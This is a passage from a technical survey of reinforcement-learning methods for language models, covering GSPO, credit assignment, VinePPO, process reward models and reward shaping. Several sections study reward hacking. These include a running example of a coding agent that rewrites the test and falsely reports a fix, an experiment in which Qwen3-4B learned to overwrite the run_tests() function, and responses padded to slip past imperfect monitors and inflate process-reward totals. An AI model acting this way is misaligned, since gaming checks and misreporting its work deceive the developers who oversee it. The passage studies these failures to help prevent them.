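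On Qwen3-30B-A3B, GSPO trained more stably than GRPO and scored higher for the same compute, even though it clipped about 100 times as many tokens. This is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, or experts. After a single update, about 10 per cent of the experts chosen for the same response had changed, which made individual token ratios change sharply. GSPO didn't need Routing Replay, a workaround that GRPO required, which reuses the original choice of experts.

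The benefit may come mostly from the clipping. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) reports a test on the same model with and without the sequence ratio as a weight, keeping the sequence-level clip in both cases. The learning curves mostly overlapped. This is unsurprising with limits as tight as Zheng and colleagues', because a response whose probability has moved in the intended direction stops contributing to the gradient before its weight can differ much from 1.

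GSPO still has length bias. Its gradient contains the factor $1/|y_i|$, which comes from the exponent in the ratio, so the two failing responses again get about −0.01 and −0.001 per token.

*Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) criticises GSPO for obscuring which tokens deserve credit, and for clipping so tightly that it may slow learning. The first complaint applies to GRPO too. GRPO's tokens have different ratios, but these measure how far each token's probability has moved since sampling, not how much the token contributed to the score. *HISPO* (2026) similarly objects that GSPO treats an entire reasoning trace as one unit. Zheng and colleagues anticipated the need for finer credit, and offer a variant that keeps the shared ratio but lets each token have its own advantage. The standard version has spread to agents, and *ACLArena* (2026) uses it for every stage of their training.

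### When token ratios are accurate enough

Five months after GSPO, much the same team at Qwen published a defence of token-level losses. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, write each token's ratio as $1 + \delta_t$, where $\delta_t$ is the token's relative change in probability. The ratio for the response is then

$$\prod_{t}(1+\delta_t) \approx 1 + \sum_t \delta_t$$

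as long as the changes are small enough to ignore their products with one another. The gradient of the left side, multiplied by the reward, is the true gradient for the whole response. The gradient of the right side is what a token-level loss computes. The two agree to first order, so training with token ratios does optimise the response's reward, provided that the model hasn't moved far since it generated the text.

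The longer the response, the less each token's probability can change before the approximation becomes inaccurate. In a 1,000-token response, if every token becomes 0.01 per cent more likely, the approximation gives 1.1 and the exact ratio is 1.105. If every token becomes 1 per cent more likely, the approximation gives 11, but the exact ratio is about 21,000.

The gap between the two policies has two sources. One is staleness, which grows with every update on the same batch. The other is software: developers usually use different programs to generate text and to train, and these compute slightly different probabilities from identical parameters. Zheng and colleagues tested both effects on a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, using maths problems with a right-or-wrong score. With one update per batch, the plain policy gradient with a token-level correction for the software mismatch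 was the most stable and scored highest. Without the correction, training quickly collapsed. Also dividing by response length kept training stable but lowered the scores, which supports Liu and colleagues' objection with evidence from a much larger model.

With two or four updates per batch, training collapsed early unless it used both clipping and Routing Replay. These experiments clipped individual tokens, and clipping whole responses was left to future work, so they don't settle whether GSPO is better. They do weaken the principle behind GSPO, because a token-level loss can work well with a response-level reward if the policy stays close to the one that generated the text.

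### Correct answers without valid reasoning

These corrections don't change what the score measures. If a maths response scores 1 for a correct final answer, every token in it gets the same positive advantage, including tokens that contain errors.

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, examined correct answers from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained only on final answers and catalogued 131 flaws in the reasoning. The most common, with 34 cases, was applying an operation without checking that it was allowed, such as dividing by $x$ when $x$ might be zero. Another 21 cases were what they call Miracle Steps, where the correct expression appeared with no derivation after invalid or disconnected working.

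To find out where these answers came from, Mang and colleagues had the model give a final answer without any working and collected its 64 most likely answers. These included the correct answer for 83 per cent of problems where the model's solutions had Miracle Steps, against 63 per cent where they had other flaws. They think the model had probably memorised some answers during pretraining. The evidence is indirect, because the test shows that the model can reach the answer without written reasoning, but not how. Wherever the answers came from, training that rewards only the final answer rewards the shortcut as much as a proof.

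Larger models also reached correct answers through faulty reasoning. On 32 problems that the small model had only ever solved that way, the reasoning was unsound in 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers and 12 of o4-mini's 25. These rates are higher than one would expect on other problems because of how the 32 were chosen.

Mang and colleagues then trained the model with a reward based on grading its reasoning against a rubric written for each problem. Miracle Steps fell by 71 per cent. The share of AIME 2024 problems that the model solved with sound reasoning at least once in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7 to 62.6 per cent. The rubric still produces a reward for the entire solution, but it changes which behaviour earns a high score.

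### Penalising a hack or discarding it

Researchers testing interventions against reward hacking built an environment where something very similar to episode B can happen. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B on LeetCode programming problems, with 16 responses per prompt. They told the model in the prompt that a function called `run_tests()` would evaluate its solution, and a flaw in the environment let the model's code overwrite that function.

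Before training, the model did this, or tried to, 0.09 per cent of the time. In every run without an intervention, it discovered the hack within about 80 to 100 steps. After 200 steps, 79 per cent of its responses to test problems failed the real tests but passed a version that the model had written itself. Another 14 per cent solved the problem and overwrote the function anyway. A correct solution doesn't need the overwrite, but the two share an advantage, so training reinforces both. (Overwriting is also useful insurance for a model that can't be sure its code is right.)

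The researchers then added monitors to flag hacked responses and compared two ways of using the flag. A penalty subtracts the value of a correct answer from the response's score. Screening discards the response, so it affects neither the group's baseline nor the gradient. If a monitor flags B in the running example, the advantages change as follows, with the group mean as the baseline.

| Episode | No intervention | B penalised | B discarded |
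|---|---|---|---|
| A (honest repair) | +1/2 | +3/4 | +2/3 |
| B (rewrites test) | +1/2 | −1/4 | No update |
| C (failure) | −1/2 | −1/4 | −1/3 |
| D (failure) | −1/2 | −1/4 | −1/3 |

The penalty makes B less likely. Discarding B only stops this update from making it more likely.

When the monitor had access to the true test results, penalties reduced the final hacking rate to about 0 per cent and screening reduced it to 0.9 per cent. Both resulting models wrote better code than one trained without the loophole. But screening didn't remove correct solutions that also overwrote the function, because they didn't count as hacks. They stayed in the batch with their full advantage and became more common during training.

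The difference was larger with imperfect monitors. One monitor was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, which was right about 80 per cent of the time during training. None of the three runs with penalties learned the hack, but one of the three with screening did. Another monitor, the language model Claude Haiku 4.5, was right only about half the time but caught roughly 85 to 95 per cent of the hacks. Penalties based on its outputs still protected against hacking, whereas two of the three screening runs learned the hack. Across all the monitors, hacking rose above 20 per cent in four screening runs and one penalty run. With three runs per setting, this evidence is only suggestive.

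This pattern is to be expected from how penalties and screening affect the scores of hacked responses. If a monitor catches a share $q$ of hacks, and the penalty cancels the reward for a pass, hacked responses score $1 - q$ on average. Training discourages them once this falls below the average score for the prompt. With screening, every hack the monitor misses still scores 1. It therefore has a positive advantage whenever another response in the group fails, so screening slows the learning of the hack without reversing it. Heavy screening also shrinks the batch, which gives each missed hack more influence.

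Penalties can also fail. On a hard problem with an average score of 0.1, the monitor has to catch more than 90 per cent of hacks before the penalty discourages them. Doubling the penalty would lower that threshold to 45 per cent, but it would also double the reward lost to each false alarm.

At the same monitor accuracy, screening out solutions flagged as hacks preserved coding performance slightly better than penalising them, by 2.3 per cent. When the monitor flags an honest solution by mistake, screening only removes it from training, but a penalty makes every token of good code less likely. The researchers attribute this to GRPO applying the penalty to the whole response. They suggest penalising only the tokens that carry out the hack, which would require a monitor that can locate them.

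The monitors also gave the model a new incentive to pad its responses. The language-model judge was less accurate on long responses, and in one run the model's responses grew far longer than in the others, which let hacks pass unnoticed.

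## Estimating credit for each token

Some methods estimate how much each token changed the expected score, instead of giving every token in a response the same advantage. They differ mainly in how they make this estimate.

### Credit as a change in value

Writing a token takes the model from state $s_t$ to a single known next state, $s_{t+1}$. If the only reward comes at the end, the token's advantage is the change in value it causes:

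$$A_t = V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

The value of a finished response is its score, $R$. Adding up the credits of all the tokens cancels the values in between and leaves $R - V(s_0)$, the score minus the value at the start. The credits therefore divide up the existing reward without adding a new goal.

The coding agent's environment always returns the same output for the same command, so the formula also works across the agent's three turns. The value starts at 1/2, then rises to 1 if the agent names the test file or falls to 1/3 if it names the source file.

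| Part of the episode | A (honest repair) | B (rewrites test) | C or D (failure) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the test | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Token that names the file | −1/6 | +1/2 | −1/6 |
| Rest of the edit | +2/3 | 0 | −1/3 |
| Report | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | +1/2 | +1/2 | −1/2 |

Uniform credit with a baseline of 1/2 gives every token the number in the bottom row, which is its own credit plus the credits of all the other tokens. Those other credits make no difference on average, so they only add noise.

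In B, accurate credit reinforces only the token that chose the exploit. A false report that the agent repaired the source code is neither reinforced nor penalized. In A, training makes the honest choice of file less likely even though the repair succeeded. Even if the agent became much better at repairs and nine in ten succeeded, naming the source file would still have a credit of −0.025, compared with +0.075 for naming the test file.

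### Learned value functions

PPO estimates values with a second network. This is usually a copy of the language model with an output layer that produces a single number, and it learns by minimising the squared difference between its predictions and the actual returns. Its predictions, $\hat{V}$, give an estimate of each token's credit:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \hat{V}(s_{t+1}) - \hat{V}(s_t)$$

Here $r_t$ is any reward that arrives with that token. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) then adds a shrinking share of the credit of later tokens:

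$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

This is the same $\lambda$ that controls how much of the return PPO replaces with predictions. At $\lambda = 1$, the predictions for later states cancel, leaving the actual return minus $\hat{V}(s_t)$.

Suppose the value network is accurate, and the token that decides whether a repair works comes ten tokens after the file name. In episode A, the file name then has an advantage of −0.17 at $\lambda = 0$, +0.23 at $\lambda = 0.95$ and +0.50 at $\lambda = 1$. With a higher $\lambda$, a later success counts more in the file name's favour. A later failure also counts more against it, so the average advantage over all repairs is −1/6 at every $\lambda$.

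In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) found large errors in PPO's value network. They trained DeepSeekMath 7B on competition problems from the MATH dataset, and estimated the true value at each reasoning step by running 256 continuations from that step. The share of the network's predictions within 0.05 of this estimate started low and reached only about 65 per cent. For most of training, the network did little better than chance at picking the best of five possible next steps. Its errors grew towards the end of a response. Kazemnejad and colleagues suspect that the network memorised early steps, which resemble its training data, and couldn't generalise to the more varied later ones.

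The network's explained variance, a standard diagnostic of how well predictions track actual returns, was between 0.7 and 0.9, so it didn't reveal the flaw. A network could probably score well on this measure by learning how hard each problem is, which doesn't help it tell a good step from a bad one.

### Sampling continuations

VinePPO replaces PPO's value network with sampling and keeps the rest of PPO. At the start of each reasoning step, it prompts the model with the text so far, samples nine continuations and averages their scores. Each token in the step gets the same credit, which is the average after the step minus the average before it. If three of nine continuations succeed before a step and eight of nine succeed after it, each token in the step gets +5/9. The model doesn't train on the continuations.

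These estimates are unbiased for any number of continuations, but they can be noisy. When the true value is 1/2, an average of nine scores has a standard error of about 0.17. Yet VinePPO's estimates were within 0.05 of the true value 70 to 90 per cent of the time. So few samples can be that accurate only if the model almost always succeeds or almost always fails from most steps. Sampling is least accurate at steps where the outcome is uncertain, which is also where credit matters most.

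A response with ten equal steps needs continuations totaling about 50 times its own length, if each continuation is as long as the part it replaces. Software can generate them in large batches, so a VinePPO iteration took at most twice as long as PPO's for DeepSeekMath 7B and five times as long for RhoMath 1.1B. VinePPO still reached PPO's best accuracy 1.51 times faster with the larger model and 3.0 times faster with the smaller. It also saves memory by not using a value network, which takes 112 GB during training for a 7-billion-parameter model.

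VinePPO had higher test accuracy than PPO, GRPO and RLOO on both MATH and GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. VinePPO and PPO differed only in how they estimated values, so the gap between them is good evidence that poor value estimates lowered PPO's accuracy. The comparison with GRPO is less conclusive. All the methods trained on the same number of responses, but that number didn't include VinePPO's continuations, and GRPO could have used the same extra compute to sample larger groups.

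### Replay noise

VinePPO assumes that feeding a text back to the model restores the state the model was in when it wrote that text, which is only approximately true. While writing, a model stores intermediate results for each token. If software recomputes them from the text, the processor may add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. A tiny difference in a probability can then change which token the software samples, and therefore the rest of the continuation.

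*Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (Matteson, 2026) measured the effect on GSM8K at tokens where the model's two most likely options had similar probabilities. Matteson estimated credit by comparing continuations after the chosen token with continuations after the most likely alternative. (This differs from the change in value. In the coding example, naming the test file would have a credit of 1 − 1/3 = 2/3 instead of 1/2.) Each comparison was run three times with the same random seeds, twice from the stored state and once from the re-fed text.

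In the main test, with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and four continuations per option, re-feeding changed the sign of the credit at 34 per cent of the tokens that had a non-zero estimate in at least one run. The two runs from the stored state disagreed at 15 per cent. Across six set-ups, re-feeding added 14 to 28 percentage points of disagreement. Most of these changes were to or from zero, and at most 6.2 per cent of estimates switched between positive and negative.

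The errors appear to average out, so Matteson considers methods that average over many tokens largely safe, but methods that select individual tokens are more vulnerable. When he selected tokens with estimated credit of at least 0.5 in either direction, the sets chosen with and without re-feeding had an overlap of 0.68 (1 means identical sets), compared with 0.84 for two runs from the stored state. In a smaller test, processor routines that always add numbers in the same order removed every disagreement, so rounding was clearly the cause.

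Zhang cites this result when he recommends that studies repeat identical runs to measure their noise. He also treats re-feeding the text, resuming the model's exact state and restoring the environment as three different things, since the environment may have changed in ways the text doesn't show. For training, replay noise is probably a smaller problem than one might infer from the 34 per cent. Matteson fixed the random seeds to isolate the effect of rounding, but VinePPO draws new random samples each time, so two sets of nine would often disagree even on a perfectly consistent machine.

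### Segments between tokens and responses

VinePPO needs too much compute for long reasoning, but estimating values at fewer points reduces the amount. *Segment Policy Optimization* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) does this by dividing a response into segments, which don't have to match its reasoning steps. The version of the method for short responses ends a segment after every five tokens that the model gave a low probability. Text that the model was nearly certain to write can't change the value much, so it makes sense to place the boundaries around uncertain choices.

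For long responses, SPO samples a tree. The model writes six openings of fixed length, continues each in six ways, and then completes each of those in six ways, which gives 216 responses. The value of a segment is the average score of the responses that pass through it, and its advantage is that value minus the average for the alternatives at the same branching point. SPO trains the model on every segment with a non-zero advantage, so it discards less of the sampled text than VinePPO does.

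On GSM8K with RhoMath 1.1B, SPO worked slightly better when segments ended after every two uncertain tokens than after every five, and much worse when they ended after every 100. With five, it reached 56.7 per cent accuracy, compared with 45.7 for GRPO. Much of this improvement is possible without estimating credit for each segment. SPO also uses a mask that restricts the loss to low-probability tokens, and when Guo and colleagues added this mask to GRPO and kept its uniform credit, accuracy rose to 53.6 per cent. SPO without the mask reached 55.0 per cent.

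They also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with the tree version, first with a limit of 2,000 tokens and then with 4,000. The table shows its accuracy on 500 MATH problems at different limits.

| Token limit in the test | Before training | GRPO | SPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2K | 56.6 | 62.0 | 73.6 |
| 4K | 74.0 | 75.2 | 82.8 |
| 32K | 83.8 | 84.0 | 84.8 |

With 32,000 tokens available, the model trained with SPO solved only four more problems out of 500 than the one trained with GRPO. SPO seems to have shortened the model's solutions more than it helped the model solve new problems.

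### A minority of uncertain tokens

Masking also works in larger models. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, used entropy to choose which tokens to train on. If the model gives the possible next tokens probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$, the entropy is

$$H_t = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j$$

The entropy of a model's next-token distribution is zero when the model is certain of the next token and highest when all tokens are equally likely. In more than a million tokens of maths reasoning by Qwen3-8B, about half had an entropy below 0.01, and only 20 per cent had an entropy above 0.672. The high-entropy tokens were often words such as "however" or "suppose", which can take an argument in a new direction.

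Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with DAPO, either on all tokens or only on the 20 per cent with the highest entropy in each batch. Every token in a response still had the same advantage, so the restriction changed which tokens contributed to the loss but not how credit was estimated.

| Model | Six maths benchmarks, all tokens | Six maths benchmarks, top 20% | AIME 2025, all tokens | AIME 2025, top 20% |
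|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 66.6 | 70.7 | 45.6 | 56.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.4 | 64.4 | 38.1 | 42.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.7 | 54.2 | 25.4 | 26.3 |

Training only on the 80 per cent of tokens with the lowest entropy made performance much worse, so most of the gain from reinforcement learning in these experiments came from the high-entropy minority. Wang and colleagues think that leaving out the low-entropy tokens helped the larger models by preserving exploration, since entropy stayed higher during training. Another possibility is that leaving them out stops the model from learning mistakes it sampled by chance. When the model is nearly certain of a token and samples it, the update is tiny. If it samples a very unlikely token instead, the update is large, and a correct final answer reinforces the mistake.

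Entropy measures uncertainty, so a mask that keeps only high-entropy tokens can remove important ones. The coding agent names the test file with probability 1/4, so the entropy of that choice is 0.56. With a cut-off of 0.672, the mask would remove this token, even though it decides whether the agent cheats. The mask would keep the token only if the probability of cheating were between about 40 and 60 per cent.

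Lafuente-Mercado warns in *ARCA* that token scores based on entropy or on changes in probability can also fail when a model is trained with LoRA, which adjusts the model through small added matrices and keeps it close to the original. The scores can become nearly uniform, or concentrate on a few positions that have little to do with the task.

### Credit from the model's own probabilities

DPO compares whole responses, but Rafailov and colleagues show that it also produces a form of token credit. They start from the best policy under a reward with a drift penalty of strength $\beta$. Let $V^*(s)$ be the value of a state under that policy, including the penalty. The best policy raises or lowers each of the reference model's probabilities according to how good the token is:

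$$\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(s_t, a_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)}{\beta}\right)$$

Taking logarithms gives

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = r(s_t, a_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)$$

The right-hand side is the token's reward plus the change in value, which is its advantage under the best policy. Over a whole response, the intermediate values cancel, so the log-ratios add up to $R - V^*(s_0)$. Two responses to the same prompt share $V^*(s_0)$, so the difference between their summed log-ratios equals the difference between their rewards. DPO assumes that the probability of preferring one response depends on this difference, and trains the model so that the log-ratios predict people's choices.

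The comparisons depend only on the total reward of each response. If 0.3 of the reward moved from the rest of the edit to the file name whenever the agent opened the source code, every total would stay the same, so no comparison could detect the change. The log-ratios wouldn't change either, because $V^*$ would adjust to compensate. The log-ratios therefore determine each token's reward only up to terms that cancel over a response.

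Suppose people's preferences in the coding example follow the test score, $\beta$ is 1 and the current policy is the reference. A perfectly trained DPO model would then have a log-ratio of +0.38 for naming the test file, −0.17 for naming the source file and +0.55 for a correct repair. These log-ratios resemble the exact credits of +1/2, −1/6 and +2/3, but they describe the perfectly trained policy rather than the current one.

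It is less clear whether real DPO models learn useful token credit. Rafailov and colleagues changed a salary and a job title in a summary of a Reddit post, and the log-ratios of a trained model stood out at both errors, but this is a qualitative result from a handful of examples. The performance gains that Zhong and colleagues got from using DPO log-ratios as rewards for PPO are stronger evidence.

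Another approach is to divide the reward model's score among the tokens. In *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization*, Koo, Yang and colleagues (2025) use SHAP and LIME, which hide parts of a text to estimate how much each token contributed to the score. They convert these estimates into positive shares that add up to one, and give each token its share of the score. They argue that this leaves the best policy unchanged, which is consistent with the total staying the same.

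But SHAP and LIME analyse the finished response, so a token can change the rewards given to earlier tokens, and PPO ignores those earlier rewards when it estimates the token's advantage. Suppose two endings lead to the same total score of 1, but SHAP attributes 0.8 of it to the first ending and 0.2 to the second. PPO would favour the first, even though neither is better. A method that seems only to divide the reward can therefore teach the model to write text that receives more credit without improving the response.

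On one chat dataset, SHAP and LIME both raised the win rate against the starting model from 48.7 to about 54 per cent. On another, SHAP lowered it from 57.6 to 53.8 per cent, while LIME raised it to 59.2. Tuned combinations of SHAP and LIME did better on both datasets.

### How much finer credit helps

If credit is unbiased, making it finer can only reduce noise. At the token that names the file in the coding example, exact credit is as precise as uniform credit with 1.5 times as many episodes. Sampling nine continuations at every step would take far more compute than running those extra episodes. In longer responses, uniform credit picks up noise from many more decisions, so finer credit can help more, but the continuations also take more compute.

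Kazemnejad and colleagues acknowledge that methods with uniform credit often perform well. They think this is because PPO's value network is so inaccurate that removing it does little harm. Their results support that explanation, and SPO's results show that better credit assignment can also beat GRPO in the same training time, at least under tight token limits. But both studies used models of 7 billion parameters or fewer on maths problems. Wang and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model with uniform credit and a mask. It scored 63.5 per cent on AIME 2024, which they describe as a record for a base model of under 600 billion parameters trained directly with reinforcement learning.

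*SSVPO* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) rearranges reasoning steps into alternative chains and credits each step with its average contribution across them, known as a Shapley value. It reports higher accuracy than GRPO, DAPO, VinePPO and SPO across seven benchmarks, with gains of up to 11.6 per cent over standard methods. Removing steps that receive no credit shortens the reasoning by up to 18.1 per cent. However, a step's average contribution across rearranged chains can differ from the change in value when the model wrote it, so the gains in accuracy may not come from estimating that change better. *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (2026) uses counterfactual estimates of each token's effect and also reports consistent improvements over GRPO on maths.

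Zhang calls uniform credit crude but workable for shorter responses, which seems fair given this evidence. The case for finer credit is strongest when a few decisions determine the result and the model can try alternatives with little compute. For a long response in which mistakes are easy to correct, it may help more to use the extra compute to sample more responses.

Finer credit wouldn't prevent Miracle Steps, in which a correct answer follows invalid reasoning. If the model would usually have reached the answer anyway, the value was already high and the invalid reasoning gets almost no penalty. If the model rarely reaches the answer, the jump to the correct expression gets most of the credit.

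## Adding rewards for intermediate steps

To penalise invalid reasoning that ends in a correct answer, a developer has to score the reasoning itself. Dividing a final score among the tokens leaves a response's total reward unchanged, but scores for intermediate steps add to that total and can change which response earns the most. If a wrong answer with ten good steps earns more than a right answer with three, training favours the wrong answer, and a better training algorithm makes the model learn this preference faster.

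### Models that score steps

A process reward model is a learned model that scores a step in a response, given the response up to the end of that step. An outcome reward model instead estimates whether the final answer will be correct.

In 2022, Uesato and colleagues compared feedback on each step with feedback on the final answer, using maths word problems. Judging steps is attractive, according to Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, because it can locate a mistake and catch a response that goes wrong midway but still reaches the right answer. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues had people check every step of many solutions and trained a model to predict their judgements. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) reports an improvement of about 8 per cent over a model trained on final answers.

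Human labels are expensive, so later researchers automated the labelling. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) sampled eight continuations after each step and labelled the step correct if any of them reached the right answer.

These models first proved useful for choosing the best of many finished solutions. Providing a training reward is much harder, because a policy in training can adapt to the model that scores its solutions.

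### Why summed scores reward extra steps

Suppose a process reward model scores each step of the coding agent's work separately. Reading the test and writing the report each score 0.9. The edit scores 0.9 if it repairs the source code, 0.2 if it rewrites the test and 0.3 if it fails. Suppose the agent also produces a fifth episode, E, in which it makes the same wrong edit as in C and then reads the test ten more times before reporting.

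| Episode | Test result | Sum of step scores | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (honest repair) | 1 | 2.7 | 3.7 |
| B (rewrites test) | 1 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| C (failure) | 0 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| E (failure, then ten extra readings) | 0 | 11.1 | 11.1 |

The step scores now rank A and B as the developer wanted, with the honest repair above the hack. But E ranks above both, because every extra reading adds 0.9 and nothing limits the number of readings.

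Gao and colleagues saw this happen when they trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct with PPO on maths problems, adding a process reward model's scores to a reward for correct answers. On a question about the tenth term of a sequence, the trained model wrote short steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Solve", which scored above 0.9. It then added single words and emoji, which scored only 0.1 to 0.2. The response still earned a total of 146.42, while a correct answer was worth 5.

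The scoring model's errors made this worse, but padding can increase the total reward even without them. A harmless sentence added to correct reasoning leaves the reasoning correct, so a model that accurately judges whether the work so far is correct will give that sentence a high score. Each score measures how good the work so far is, so adding up the scores rewards the policy again for every step that merely keeps the work correct.

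### Shaping rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Potential-based shaping avoids this problem by paying only for the change in position. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that a developer can add the following reward to any step without changing which policies are best:

$$F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor and the potential $\Phi$ can be any function of the state, even a badly wrong one. In a finite episode, the potential has to be zero at the end, a condition that *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) attributes to later work. The discounted sum of the added rewards is then

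$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0) = -\Phi(s_0)$$

Every total reward for a given prompt therefore shifts by the same amount, so the policy gains nothing by going around a loop. Individual steps in the loop can still earn positive rewards, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, but negative rewards on other steps cancel them by the end.

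In the coding example, suppose the potential is the score of the latest step, with zero at the start and the end. The added rewards in episode C are then +0.9, −0.6 and −0.3, which sum to zero. Those in episode E also sum to zero, however many times the agent reads the test.

Potential-based shaping affects policy gradients even less than the theorem suggests. If training uses full returns without discounting, shaping changes the noise in the updates but not their average. The shaping rewards from step $t$ onwards add up to $-\Phi(s_t)$, so the return becomes $G_t - \Phi(s_t)$, which is the same as subtracting a baseline that depends on the text so far.

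*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also shows that any other kind of added reward, such as a bonus for reaching a milestone, can make a worse policy optimal unless more is known about the task. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that giving a milestone bonus only once stops a policy from collecting it repeatedly, but can still change which episodes the policy learns to produce.

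Jia and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about rewards estimated from sampled continuations. They prove that the advantages of any fixed policy are valid step rewards, because their expected sum under a new policy equals that policy's expected score minus a constant. Using the expected return after each step (its Q-value) as the reward can instead lead to a worse policy, because a step is rewarded for being in a good position even if it did nothing to improve that position, as in the padding example.

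Potential-based shaping is guaranteed to preserve whatever the outcome reward favours, even when that reward is flawed, so A and B are tied again. It is useful when the final score is right but arrives too late. A developer who wants to discourage test tampering or Miracle Steps has to change the goal deliberately.

### Clipping and taking differences

Gao and colleagues tried two remedies for padding. Clipping subtracts a threshold $\eta$ from each score and sets any positive result to zero. With $\eta = 0.8$, a step that scores 0.95 gets 0 and a step that scores 0.3 gets −0.5, so extra steps can no longer add reward. Delta gives each step its score minus the next step's score, except that the second-to-last step keeps its full score and the last gets 0. The step rewards therefore add up to the first step's score.

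| Reward used in training | Accuracy on MATH (per cent) |
|---|---|
| No training | 24.9 |
| Correct answers only | 30.6 |
| Plus an outcome reward model | 30.6 |
| Plus raw step scores | 11.2 |
| Plus clipped scores | 30.3 |
| Plus Delta | 30.7 |
| Plus clipping and Delta | 31.4 |

The figure for raw step scores comes from the first of five passes through the data because accuracy fell later. The remedies prevented this decline, but the best combination improved on rewarding only correct answers by less than a point. Penalising length was not an adequate substitute for the remedies, since in tests on artificially padded solutions, the padded version could still score higher than the original even with a fixed penalty per step.

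Delta resembles potential-based shaping, but its total reward still includes the first step's score, so it loses the guarantee that the added rewards don't change which policies are optimal. For example, suppose good steps score 1, bad steps score −1 and a correct answer adds 1. A wrong response with a good first step then totals 1, which is more than the 0 for a correct response with a bad first step.

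Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models*, measured how often such reversals occur in about 84,000 responses to multi-subject exam questions, with each line of reasoning labelled good or bad. The labels could reward long, plausible reasoning that led to the wrong answer. When the labels were simply added up, 3.2 per cent of responses were wrong yet had the highest total for their question. Another 44.8 per cent were correct but fell short of the highest total, although some may have lost only to another correct response. Delta reduced the share of correct responses that fell short to 0.6 per cent of all responses, but raised the share of wrong responses with the highest total to 13.5 per cent.

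Two other corrections removed both kinds of error. The simpler one subtracts the response's average step score from each step's score, so the step rewards add up to zero. But this analysis ranks existing responses, and training may behave differently. If the last of ten steps scores 1 point higher, its adjusted reward rises by 0.9 and the other nine each fall by 0.1. The total is unchanged, but PPO would credit the last step with +0.9 and ignore the earlier deductions, as it does with rewards based on SHAP, so the policy could still learn to seek high step scores.

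Group normalisation can also weaken the guarantee. *TACO* (2026), which trains tool-using agents, adds a potential difference but normalises it as GRPO does. The paper presents the theorem as a reason for the design, not as a guarantee about the trained model.

### Replacing the sum with a minimum

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different remedy, called PURE. They noticed that when researchers use process reward models to choose among finished solutions, they usually judge each solution by its worst step, while reinforcement learning adds up the step scores.

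PURE treats each reasoning step as one action. The state is the prompt plus the earlier steps, and the process reward model gives step $t$ a score $r_t$. In the usual sum-form, the return is the sum of the scores from that step onwards. In PURE's min-form, if $w$ is the worst of $n$ steps, the return is

$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w \end{cases}$$

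Steps up to and including the worst one share its score, and later steps get nothing. To implement this without rewriting the training code, Cheng and colleagues transform the scores:

$$r_i^* = \frac{\exp(-r_i/T)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} \exp(-r_j/T)}\; r_i$$

The fraction gives the most weight to the lowest scores. As the temperature $T$ approaches zero, the worst step keeps its score and the others drop to zero, so the transformed scores sum to the min-form return. The software assigns each transformed score to the last token of its step and then computes an ordinary token-level PPO loss.

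The table shows one of their training examples, a wrong solution to a problem about rotating a complex number. The first three steps plan the solution and the other six carry it out. The credits leave out the baseline, and the min-form column uses $T = 1$.

| Step | Score | Sum-form credit | Min-form credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (planning) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 |
| 2 (planning) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 |
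| 3 (planning) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5 (first error) | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

Sum-form credit makes the planning more likely and the attempt to solve the problem less likely, while min-form credit makes every step less likely, most of all the first error. The actual experiments used $T = 0.1$, which distinguishes less between the steps in this example. By the formula, the first five steps would all get about −0.66, so sound planning would get the full penalty for the later errors, much as it would with a single score for the final answer.

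Min-form credit also keeps returns within the range of a single score, but it changes the goal. The policy now maximises the score of its worst step, whether or not the final answer is right.

### What happened in training

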